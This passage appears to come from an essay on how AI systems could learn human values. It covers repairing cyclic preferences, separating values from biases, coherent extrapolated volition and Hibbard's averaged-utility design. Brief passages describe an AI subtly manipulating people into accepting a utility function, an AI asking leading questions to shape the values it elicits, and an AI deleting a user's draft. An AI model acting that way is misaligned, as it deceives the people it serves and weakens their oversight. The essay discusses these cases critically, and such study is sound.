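Finding the fewest statements to drop is also NP-hard. Rauer and colleagues' program starts by finding some cycles rather than listing them all in advance. It uses optimization to find the fewest statements whose removal breaks those cycles, then checks whether any cycles remain. If any do, it adds them to its list and tries again.

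They tested it on artificial statements, pooling three simulated people's preferences each time. In the largest cases in the simpler of their two preference languages, about 470 statements produced about 4,000 arrows. Even the repairs that discarded the fewest statements dropped between 34% and 37% of them, which removed nearly half of the arrows. One person would presumably contradict herself less than three people with randomly generated tastes contradict one another.

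The test also compared dropping the fewest statements with removing the fewest arrows. Dropping the fewest statements removed on average only 6% more arrows than necessary in the simpler language, and 30% more in the richer one. Removing the fewest arrows meant dropping about 1.6 times as many statements in both languages. Dropping the fewest statements therefore looks like the better compromise, and it is also easier to explain to the person who made the statements.

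### Splitting strengths into scores and cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed a method called HodgeRank, which takes account of how strong each preference is. Let Y(i,j) be the amount by which someone prefers option i to option j, with a negative number if she prefers j. It could be the difference between two ratings, or the log odds of her choices. HodgeRank finds the scores s that minimize

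Σ w(i,j) [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j)]²

over all the pairs she has compared, where the weight w(i,j) can reflect how often she compared them. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in a time that grows with the cube of the number of options. Whatever the score differences fail to explain is purely cyclic: at each option, the leftover margins in its favour and against it cancel out. That is the Hodge decomposition.

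Suppose someone prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. She has compared each pair once, so an option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options:

s(A) = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
s(B) = (−3 + 2)/3 = −1/3
s(C) = (−2 + 1)/3 = −1/3

| Comparison | Stated strength | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
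| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The scores account for only 2/14, or about 14%, of the squared strength. The other 86% is a loop of strength 2 from A to B to C and back to A. Jiang and colleagues regard the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is large, as here, they conclude that the data have no reasonable overall ranking. They also warn against dismissing such cycles as errors, because even one person can produce them by judging options on several criteria.

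A smallest-change repair that takes strength into account would drop the weakest arrow, C over A, and rank A first, B second and C third. HodgeRank also ranks A first but ties B and C, because it uses indirect evidence about them as well as her direct comparison. She directly prefers B to C by 2, but she also prefers C to A by 1 and A to B by 3, which together put C ahead of B by 4. Least squares gives this indirect comparison half the weight of the direct one, because it combines two judgments that could each be wrong, so the two cancel exactly. Dropping the weakest arrow removes the indirect comparison and leaves only the direct one.

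We can't tell from her answers which repair is right, because the same three numbers fit two explanations. If she made a mistake in ranking C over A, dropping that answer makes sense. If all three answers are equally prone to error, least squares makes better use of them. Asking her again may not help, since she might give the same numbers.

HodgeRank's answer also depends on the scale used to measure preference strength. If her strengths were 9, 4 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1, B would score −5/3 and C would score −1, putting C above B. If they were the square roots of 3, 2 and 1, B would come out slightly ahead of C. The order of the three strengths is the same in every version, so dropping the weakest arrow always gives A, B, C. A designer therefore needs a reason to think that a preference of strength 2 is twice as strong as one of strength 1 before trusting HodgeRank on a close call.

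Different repairs could lead an AI to opposite decisions. For example, it might be offered either B for certain or a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. If C over A is dropped, the two remaining strengths give utilities of 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The gamble is then worth only 1.5, so the AI would take B. With the HodgeRank scores, B and C are equally good, so any chance of A makes the gamble better and the AI would take it.

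Xing shows that when all the choice probabilities are near 50%, fitting Bradley-Terry gives almost the same scores as applying HodgeRank to the log odds. Both methods therefore discard the same cyclic part of the preferences, and HodgeRank's main advantage is that it also measures how large that part is.

The remainder can also show where a ranking fails. Jiang and colleagues divide it into local cycles, which involve three options that the person has compared with one another, and longer cycles that can't be broken down into local ones. If most of the remainder comes from local cycles, the ranking may be unreliable for options ranked close together but sound for those far apart. In their example, a group of gourmets can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The same could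 be true of one person's tastes. An AI with such a ranking could safely choose between the groups but should be careful when choosing between foods in the same group.

HodgeRank can estimate a missing comparison only if a chain of other comparisons links the two options. If someone has compared monuments only with monuments and animals only with animals, the data determine relative scores within each group but not between the groups. The usual way of computing the solution sets each group's average score to zero, so the average monument gets the same score as the average animal, although the person never made that judgment.

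When every arrow has the same strength, HodgeRank leaves an already consistent ranking unchanged, as EGEDmin does. It also returns a single answer if ties are acceptable. But niplav found that HodgeRank lost more of the consistent parts of people's preferences than EGEDmin did. In tests with seven options, HodgeRank preserved 83% of the largest consistent parts on average, while EGEDmin preserved 93%. With unequal strengths, HodgeRank can overturn a consistent ranking. In Xing's example, applying it to the log odds puts B above A, as Bradley-Terry does.

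### Keeping the cycles in the model

A designer can also delay resolving the inconsistencies and learn a model that can represent preference cycles. Such a model takes two options together as input and estimates which one the person would choose, without first scoring each separately.

*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) takes this approach. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which a program updates with new data. Earlier preference models used one to estimate a hidden utility function. Chau and colleagues instead estimate a function g(x,y) of both options, which is positive if the person prefers x and negative if she prefers y. Swapping the options must reverse the sign, but g(A,B), g(B,C) and g(C,A) can all be positive, so the function can represent a cycle. They tested the method on simulated and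 real data and concluded that preferences that don't fit a single ranking are "ubiquitous". This is consistent with Xing's small misfit for Chatbot Arena, because cycles can be common without accounting for much of the overall pattern of preferences.

Language-model developers have similar options. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), many alternatives to Bradley-Terry still assume transitivity because they reduce each answer to one number before making a decision, even when they first rate it on several dimensions. Pairwise models can represent cycles, but the number of comparisons needed to rank answers grows with the square of the number of answers. For 100 answers, a reward model needs 100 scores, while a pairwise model may need 4,950 comparisons. The paper proposes separating the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part.

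A model with cycles still has no best option. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes Nash learning from human feedback as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. This method treats the choice as a game in which two players each propose an answer and try to have the one that people prefer. The solution is a strategy that no other strategy beats on average, and it may involve choosing at random.

In the worked example, using the strengths as payoffs gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2. Any fixed choice breaks even on average against this mixture. For example, always proposing A gains 3 against B one-sixth of the time and loses 1 against C half of the time. C gets the highest probability because it beats A, whereas HodgeRank ties C for last place and dropping the weakest arrow puts it alone in last place. The game takes all three preferences into account, but it produces a rule for choosing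 at random, not a utility function. A person who wants one holiday or one medical treatment may not want it chosen at random.

### Preferences over gambles

These repairs all start from comparisons between definite options. Preferences between lotteries can also violate the continuity and independence axioms, and niplav found no satisfactory general way to repair them.

One attempt stores a single preference strength for each pair of outcomes and applies HodgeRank. But some preferences between lotteries can't be stored this way. Suppose someone is choosing between lotteries that yield either A or B. She prefers a 60% chance of A to a 50% chance, but an 80% chance to a 90% chance, perhaps because she likes some suspense. The first preference implies that A is better than B, and the second implies the opposite. One number can't represent both, and two numbers wouldn't record which lotteries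 she was comparing.

Recording every preference between lotteries avoids that loss, but there are infinitely many lotteries, and an arbitrary set of preferences among them may have no finite description. niplav could not find an algorithm for repairing preferences in this form. The choice of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms as the target is also open to question, since niplav adopted them for convenience and did not endorse them as the ideal of rationality.

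A designer can avoid the problem by asking only about outcomes that are certain, repairing inconsistencies in those preferences, and ranking gambles by expected utility. As Hibbard noted, the resulting ranking automatically satisfies continuity and independence. But it also rules out the Allais pattern in advance, so the AI would override one of the person's two choices, or treat both as ties, even if the person stands by them.

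## How can an AI tell what a person values from what the person gets wrong?

The methods for repairing preference cycles make a person's choices consistent, but they can't detect a consistent mistake. A gambler who always overrates long shots may have no cycle to repair, yet her error costs her money. An AI designed to help her has to separate what she values from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, but it can observe only her behaviour, which depends on both.

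### Two gamblers who place the same bets

At racetracks, people lose far more by betting on outsiders than on favourites. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, analysed records of 6.4 million horse starts in the United States. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%.

Suppose a gambler is barely willing to stake $1 on a horse at 100 to 1. If it wins, she gets her dollar back and $100 more. An average loss of 61% means such a horse wins about once in 259 races (0.39/101 ≈ 1/259).

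She may care only about money and misjudge the odds. In that case, the bet is worth a dollar to her if she thinks the horse wins once in 101 races. Or she may know the true odds and love the gamble. If losing the dollar has utility 0 and keeping it has utility 1, the bet is worth making if winning has utility 259. Money alone would give the win a utility of 101, so the rest must come from something like excitement or bragging rights.

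The same calculation works at any odds. Whatever bets people make on which horse will win, a set of misjudged chances and a set of utilities can explain them equally well. But the right response from an AI depends on which explanation is true. It should tell the gambler who misjudges the chances what they are, and it should probably leave the one who loves gambling alone.

Other kinds of bet provide more evidence. In an exacta, the gambler names the horses that will come first and second, in order. Let O₁ be the odds against horse A winning, and O₂ the odds against horse B coming second if A wins. The two explanations predict different odds E for the exacta:

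misjudged chances: E = (O₁ + 1)(O₂ + 1) − 1
love of risk: U(E) = U(O₁) × U(O₂)

Here U is the utility function worked out from the simple bets. Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudged chances predicted the actual prices better.

This shows that bettors give unusual weight to chances and not to prizes, but it doesn't establish that this weighting is a mistake. Snowberg and Wolfers note that it could be a preference for certain kinds of gamble. A gambler might know that her horse wins once in 259 races and still choose to bet as if it won once in 101, because she enjoys hoping.

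The AI could tell a gambler the true odds and see what she does. If she stops betting, most of us would conclude that she had been making a mistake, but hearing the odds may instead have spoiled her fun. To choose between these explanations, the AI needs an assumption about which of her choices to trust.

### Why behaviour and simplicity aren't enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person using a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her when p(R) = π, where π is what she would do in every possible situation.

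For any reward function at all, some planner fits. The proof simply uses a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Even a complete record of her behaviour, including what she would do if someone told her the odds, therefore rules out no values. All of these explanations could fit the same gambler:

| What she values | How she chooses | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
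| Money | Overrates long shots | Tell her the true odds |
| The thrill of long shots | Correctly | Let her bet |
| Nothing | By habit | Anything |
| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly | Keep her doing it |
| Losing money | Overrates long shots and picks what serves her aims worst | Help her lose money |

Most of these explanations look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the absurd ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the program for any pair that fits her behaviour into a program for the behaviour itself. Describing her behaviour therefore takes hardly any more code than the simplest explanation of it. The explanation that she values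 nothing and just behaves like this takes hardly any more code than her behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

If (p, R) fits, so does the pair in which she has the opposite values and pursues them as badly as possible. The program for this pair is also only slightly longer, because it needs just two extra minus signs. Both results assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly, as ordinary languages can.

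Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is more complex than the empty ones. They argue that it would have to contain a great deal of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to distinguish taste from error, which different cultures do differently. This seems plausible, but the practical problem would remain even if the right explanation were among the simplest, because a preference for simplicity could not separate it from its opposite.

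Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view through a thought experiment. He imagined an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. The AI could imitate her perfectly, but to do better than her, it would have to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. He wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought" for this purpose. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help here because a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes.

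People routinely judge which of one another's choices reflect values and which reflect mistakes. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, people think of the last two digits of their social security number before saying what they would pay for a box of chocolates, and those with higher digits offer more. The forum post *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* points out that someone who enjoyed naming prices close to numbers she had just heard would behave the same way. But *Three anchorings* observes that almost everyone calls the effect a bias, and nobody argues that people really value naming such prices.

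Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what counts as a reasonable value or a reasonable way to pursue it. Designers could give an AI the same assumptions. The theorem shows only that data can't replace these assumptions, not that they must be elaborate. They are likely to be least reliable where people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais pattern in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other side.

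### Assuming a bias

One way is to tell the AI which biases to expect. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that calculates how likely many possible combinations of values, false beliefs and impatience are, given a person's actions. The program assumes hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by 1/(1 + k × delay). It allows for both naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, and sophisticated people, who do.

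In their main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A program that treats errors as random would take this as evidence that she prefers doughnuts. But suppose she is naive, with k = 1, and values a doughnut at 10 and the café at V. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six. She heads for the café, so

V/7 > 10/5, which means V > 14.

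At the door of the doughnut shop, the café is still two steps away. She goes in, so

V/3 < 10, which means V < 30.

Alice's walk therefore shows that she values the café more than the doughnut, but at most three times as much. These numbers are illustrative, since the program also has to estimate k. If she were sophisticated, she would take a longer route that avoided the doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human observers. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café rated explanations for her route. The highest-rated explanation was that she gave in to temptation or, when she took the longer way round, that she was avoiding it. In another, 71 people explained similar routes without knowing what the walker liked or knew. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation, both in their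 explanations and in the program's calculations. For example, the walker might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open. Even with a short list of possible biases, several explanations can fit the same evidence.

The third experiment is closest to what an AI would need to do. Fifty people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought she did. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. But it is evidence against the idea that people infer a preference for whatever someone chooses most often.

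All three experiments tested whether the program's conclusions matched observers', not whether either was right about the walker, who was a figure on a small map. Evans and colleagues list better standards of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for later work. The method also depends on giving the program the right list of biases. If the walker's real reason isn't on the list, the program will attribute her behaviour to something that is.

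A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer, if the AI knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals her preference. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer from repeated yes-or-no decisions how much worse a person considers one kind of mistake than the other. It proves that this is easier to learn when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that results like these must still rest on some assumption about how people decide.

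### Learning the bias

Perhaps the AI could learn a person's biases as well as their values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An AI that assumed the wrong bias might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

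Their program trains a neural network to imitate the planner, then searches for the rewards that would make this network behave like the person. To get around the impossibility result, they assume that people have the same biases in similar tasks. They also assume either that the AI is given what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to rational. In the second case, the network starts as an imitation of a perfect planner and adjusts from there.

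They tested this on 12 simulated people moving around small mazes. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half also made random errors. The score was how much of the available reward an AI would collect for the simulated person if it acted on the rewards it had inferred:

| How the program modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
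| Assumed random errors only | 79.7% |
| Learned the biases, knowing the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned the biases, starting close to rational | 86.4% |
| Learned the biases, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without an assumption about what the person wanted or how rational she was, the program learned almost nothing useful about her values, but it still predicted her actions well. For a perfectly rational simulated person, it predicted 72% of her moves in new mazes, while the program that started by modeling her as close to rational predicted 64%. A designer who judged the two programs by their predictions would have chosen the one that learned almost nothing useful about her values.

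Learning the biases also made planning less accurate, because it relied on a neural network instead of an exact planner. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planner scored 98%, and the two successful learning methods scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner, which assumed near-perfect rationality, also did well with most of the biased people who made no random errors, but it scored below 10% for two of the people who made them. Its average over all 12 people was 72%, which is worse than learning the biases.

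The experiment used simulated people, and real people's biases may vary from task to task. Someone can be overconfident about deadlines but timid about money. Shah and colleagues recommend combining what psychologists know about biases with learning from data.

### Armstrong's plan for building a person's values

In 2019, Armstrong responded to the impossibility result with a research agenda for finding people's values in the way they think, because two people can do the same thing for opposite reasons. In the 2017 paper's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. An AI could tell which she wanted if it could see whether she was estimating her chances of winning from her cards or from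 Bob's manner, and whether she would fold if those chances got better or if they got worse.

The agenda begins with partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, inside a person's mental model of the world, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". Nobody has thought about every such comparison, so the AI would ask brief hypothetical questions, or predict the answers. It would avoid long or leading questions because they can create new preferences. An AI scored on the values it elicits would have a reason to ask leading questions, a problem Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

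Each partial preference then gets a weight based on how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong would reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, where familiar ideas may no longer apply. For example, someone may have a strong opinion about what we would owe to plants if they were conscious, but her idea of a plant comes from a world where they aren't.

The next step extends these preferences to situations the person has never considered. A fear of muggers, for example, might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The AI then adds the weighted preferences together. Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in compromise, because few preferences are complete opposites. In his example, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

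A person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, change the weights of her other preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smoker's craving has a weight of 5 and her wish to be healthy has a weight of 4. The AI would then help her smoke. If her wish not to have the craving halves the craving's weight to 2.5, the AI would help her stay healthy instead. A weak meta-preference may not be enough to override a strong desire. Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels, so that each can affect only preferences at lower levels. Some are about the procedure itself, such as a philosopher's wish to give more weight to her higher-level preferences. The procedure produces a single utility function for one person at roughly one time.

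Armstrong says this function is constructed rather than discovered. Treating partial preferences as the raw material of a person's values is a normative assumption, and so are many later choices. One contributor to the discussion agreed and concluded that once a designer has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against.

That makes it hard to say what an error would be. Armstrong answers that the details shouldn't matter much, provided that every reasonable version of the procedure avoids disasters. If a version led towards killing everyone, people's strong preference against being killed would correct it. This is reassuring about outcomes that almost everybody rejects, but it helps less with ordinary decisions, where two reasonable versions might choose different careers for the same person.

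Other contributors doubted that the steps would work. One said that he valued conscious experiences that were good for those who had them, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Extending this preference to every possible world would mean solving a hard philosophical problem, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could do that. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do this yet, but thought the difficulty belonged to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what the person's concepts refer to. Another contributor asked what the utility function would take as its input, since nobody had said how the AI would represent the world.

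Armstrong argued that a very intelligent AI would recognize any failure that was obvious to us. One objection was that if a separate procedure produces the utility function before the AI receives it, the AI's intelligence can't improve the function. Armstrong replied that he was thinking of an AI that approximates an ideal version of the procedure. That makes his argument more coherent, but the argument then depends on the ideal version, which nobody has specified precisely.

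People may also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggested involving them in the process. He also raised the possibility of the AI subtly manipulating people into accepting the function if it were safe enough. A contributor objected that people would trust the AI even less if they found out, and that it would be better to let them change the function and learn from the consequences. The choice-blindness experiments support this objection, because people's acceptance would be weak evidence that the function was right.

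### What people would want if they knew more

Armstrong's procedure starts from what people are like now, so the utility function it builds for a bigot would be bigoted. An older proposal would have the AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition in 2004.

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B. Yudkowsky extends the idea from missing facts to other shortcomings. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together.

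The AI would act only where its predictions of what people would want agree, and Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He also warned that the AI may be unable to predict what a person would want, that the improved person may still contradict herself, and that her wishes may differ so much from her present ones that her present self would not recognize them.

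The proposal assumes that reflection leads people to a particular set of values. Imagine a reader who gives liberty a weight of 0.51 and equality a weight of 0.49. She prefers books she already agrees with, and each one increases the gap between her weights and an even balance by 10%. After about 41 books she cares only about liberty. If she had started at 0.49 for liberty, she would have ended up caring only about equality. But if each book shrank the gap by 10%, she would end up near 0.5 from either starting point. Whether reflection converges therefore depends on how it changes people, which the phrase "if they thought longer" doesn't specify.

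There is some evidence that the order of questions affects people's answers. In a 1948 survey experiment, fewer than 40% of Americans would let Communist reporters work freely in the United States when asked this first. More than 70% agreed when first asked whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union. Longer reflection might remove this effect, because people would eventually consider both questions. Nobody knows whether it would do the same for deeper disagreements. Armstrong worried that people who thought for a very long time might simply drift until their values happened to stop changing.

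Yudkowsky's design partly addresses this problem, since the AI would not act where the possible results diverge. That protects people from an arbitrary outcome, but the AI will have little to do if the results diverge on most important questions. Designers also have to decide what counts as an improvement in someone's thinking. A devout person may think losing her faith would be a failure of reflection, while an atheist may think keeping it would be. Choosing between such views requires normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for inferring present values.

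### The same dispute in economics

Economists face this problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that uses people's choices without assuming that consistent preferences lie behind them. Option x is unambiguously better than option y for someone if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and however the options are presented.

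Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. She never chooses B when A is available, so A is unambiguously better than B. She also never chooses C when B is available, so B is unambiguously better than C. But she chooses C over A when those are the only two options, and A when B is also available, so the criterion does not rank A and C.

This relation can never contain a cycle. If it did, every option in the cycle would be unambiguously worse than another one, and a person offered exactly those options could choose none of them, yet people do choose something. However, the relation can have many gaps. For example, someone whose choice between one apple and two apples a day later reverses when both options are pushed further into the future has no unambiguous preference between them. The criterion therefore doesn't usually produce a utility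 function.

Bernheim and Rangel would fill some of the gaps by discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their situation. An American in London who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car has not shown a preference for being hit. In the gambler's case, an economist could discard the bets she made before learning the true odds and keep the later ones.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this approach in 2016. In their view, behavioural economists who correct people's choices imagine a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and expect that removing the errors will reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. For example, a cafeteria customer might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. She knows what both are and has made no mistake in logic.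 Even if she reasoned perfectly, her appetite might still depend on what she saw first.

This criticism is strongest against attempts to recover a complete set of true preferences. It is weaker against correcting a false belief about a fact, as with the pedestrian. Bernheim later limited mistakes to cases where people misunderstand their options. An AI can use that narrower test to identify a gambler who has the odds wrong, but not to choose between cake and fruit, or between one apple today and two tomorrow.

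Sugden instead proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without first working out what people really prefer. An AI following this approach would tell the gambler the true odds and let her decide whether to bet. It would need to know whether she loves the thrill or misjudges her chances only if it had to place the bet for her.

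## Can an AI's objective be the average of everyone's values?

Many decisions that a powerful AI might make, such as how to respond to an epidemic, would affect millions of people who want different things. One simple way to serve them all is to have each person score the possible results and then pick the result with the best average. Hibbard turned this idea into a mathematical design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) and later expanded it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Many researchers still start from a similar idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes four common assumptions about alignment, including that an AI serving several people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

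### Learning first and acting later

Hibbard argues that people can't write down their values accurately, so an AI has to learn them by observing people. He compares this to machine translation, which worked poorly when linguists wrote the rules and better when programs learned from large samples of text. He sees a circular problem, because learning human values well requires a powerful AI, which isn't safe until it has learned them.

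His solution uses two agents. The first only learns. It studies a long record of how people behave and looks for the program q that maximizes

P(record | q) × 4⁻ᴸ,

where P(record | q) is the probability that q would produce the record and L is the length of q in bits. The second factor favours simple explanations, because each extra bit divides a program's score by four. The winning program is a model of the world, including everyone in it.

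The record has to include how people respond to an AI, but the learning agent must not act. Hibbard therefore adds many surrogate agents to talk with people in its place. Each surrogate communicates with only one person and never with other surrogates, so none can build a model of society.

Hibbard proves that the learning agent has no reason to report a false model. Its score depends only on the program and on a record that is complete before it reports anything, so a false report can't raise the score. It also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report. But the proof doesn't cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes are safe AIs of about human ability, so part of the chicken-and-egg problem remains with them.

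The second agent acts. It evaluates a possible future using the model of each person as she is now, a choice that matters for wireheading. It shows the modelled person an interactive visualization of a short period at the end of that future and asks her to rate it from 0 to 1. Parents or guardians answer for young children.

The model is probabilistic, so the same modelled person might give several different answers. Her rating is their average:

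u(d, z) = Σ P(r) w(r) / Σ P(r).

Here d is the person, z is a possible history of the world up to some future moment, r is a reply she might give within the time limit, P(r) is the probability of that reply, and w(r) is the number it contains. Suppose she has a 50% chance of answering 0.8, a 30% chance of answering 0.6, and a 20% chance of not answering in time. Her rating is then (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.725.

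The AI's utility for that history is the average of everyone's ratings:

U(z) = (1/|D|) Σ u(d, z), with the sum running over every person d in D.

D is the set of people on a list the designers compile, and |D| is the number of people in it. Since the AI can't be sure which history its actions will lead to, it weights the utility of each possible history by its probability. It also adds up utility over time, multiplying the value of each later step by another factor of γ, a number below 1. Hibbard wants γ to be close to 1 so that long-term consequences count. A benefit 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value if γ is 0.99, but less than 0.003% if γ is 0.9.

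### Where a person's inconsistency goes

This design works even if people's preferences contain cycles. Suppose someone compares three possible futures in pairs and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the AI asks her to rate each future separately, she might give A 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.55. Those ratings put A first, C second and B third, so all three futures are ranked without a cycle.

She is still inconsistent, but her inconsistency now appears as shifting ratings. If she has just heard good news, or if the question is worded differently, she might answer 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 instead. Each set of ratings gives a complete and transitive order, but the two orders differ.

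People's answers also depend on the format of the question. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people often chose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Rating an option is more like pricing it than choosing it, so an AI that relies on ratings may favour long shots on behalf of people who would choose the safe bet.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from her mistakes. Hibbard's design separates them by assuming that a person's value for a future is whatever number she would give it after exploring it. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a fairly natural one. The design also removes one important kind of mistake, misjudged probabilities, because the AI works out how likely each result is and people only rate the results. A gambler who overrates long shots can't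 pass that error on to the AI, but she can still be wrong about how much she would enjoy winning.

### Does averaging filter out inconsistency?

Hibbard uses the average to balance the interests of different people. It is also meant to remove the inconsistencies in individual ratings, acting as "a sort of low-pass filter". In electronics, a low-pass filter smooths out a signal's rapid fluctuations and keeps its slower changes.

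This works well for noise. Suppose each person's rating of a future differs from her settled view by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average, which measures how far it typically strays from the true average, is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 people that is

0.2/√10,000 = 0.002.

If two futures have true averages of 0.53 and 0.50, errors of that size will almost never reverse their order.

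Now suppose a shared bias raises everyone's rating of the second future by 0.05, perhaps because it looks more familiar. The averages become 0.53 and 0.55, and the AI picks the wrong future. Asking eight billion people instead of 10,000 would cut the standard error to about 0.000002 but leave the bias at 0.05, so the AI would become more certain of the wrong answer.

Errors don't have to be identical to cause trouble. If people's errors about a future have a correlation of just 0.05, the typical error of the average is

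0.2 × √(0.05 + 0.95/n),

where n is the number of people. This never falls below about 0.045. An unlimited number of people with slightly correlated errors would therefore be no more accurate than 20 people with independent ones. A bias does no harm if it raises every future by the same amount, as general cheerfulness might, because the order stays the same. The harmful biases are those that favour some futures over others.

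Psychologists have found such biases in how people judge experiences. *Human Compatible*, a book on AI safety by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman. In one trial, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its worst (or best) moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted.

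If people rated the two trials from memory, the average would probably favour the longer one, however many people took part. Russell doesn't think this preference is necessarily a mistake, since memories affect people's later lives. But an AI meant to reduce discomfort can't rely on averaging to correct for the effect of memory.

Hibbard's design may also add shared biases. Everyone sees futures through the same visualization software, which could make a crowded city look more exciting than it would be to live in. A single learning agent also builds all the models of people, so if it tends to overestimate how much people mean what they say, it will make that error about everyone.

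Noise is the easier problem. The formula for u(d, z) already averages over all the answers one modelled person might give, so much of the noise would disappear even if the AI served only that person. Averaging over many people helps most with moods and accidents that affect only some people at the time the AI models them.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's. Russell gives the example of Alice, who would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. A pinprick and a lollipop might be worth −1 and +1 to her, or −1,000 and +1,000, and she would make the same choice. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that nobody could ever discover such a difference in strength of feeling between two minds.

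Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding people's utilities. But he thinks a designer has to combine them somehow, because an AI that served only one person would make that person a dictator. He limits every rating to the range from 0 to 1 to give each person the same say, and compares this to "one person, one vote".

The limit does prevent one well-known problem. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", someone whose pleasures are so intense that maximizing total utility would mean giving him everything. In Hibbard's average, the monster can't contribute more than 1.

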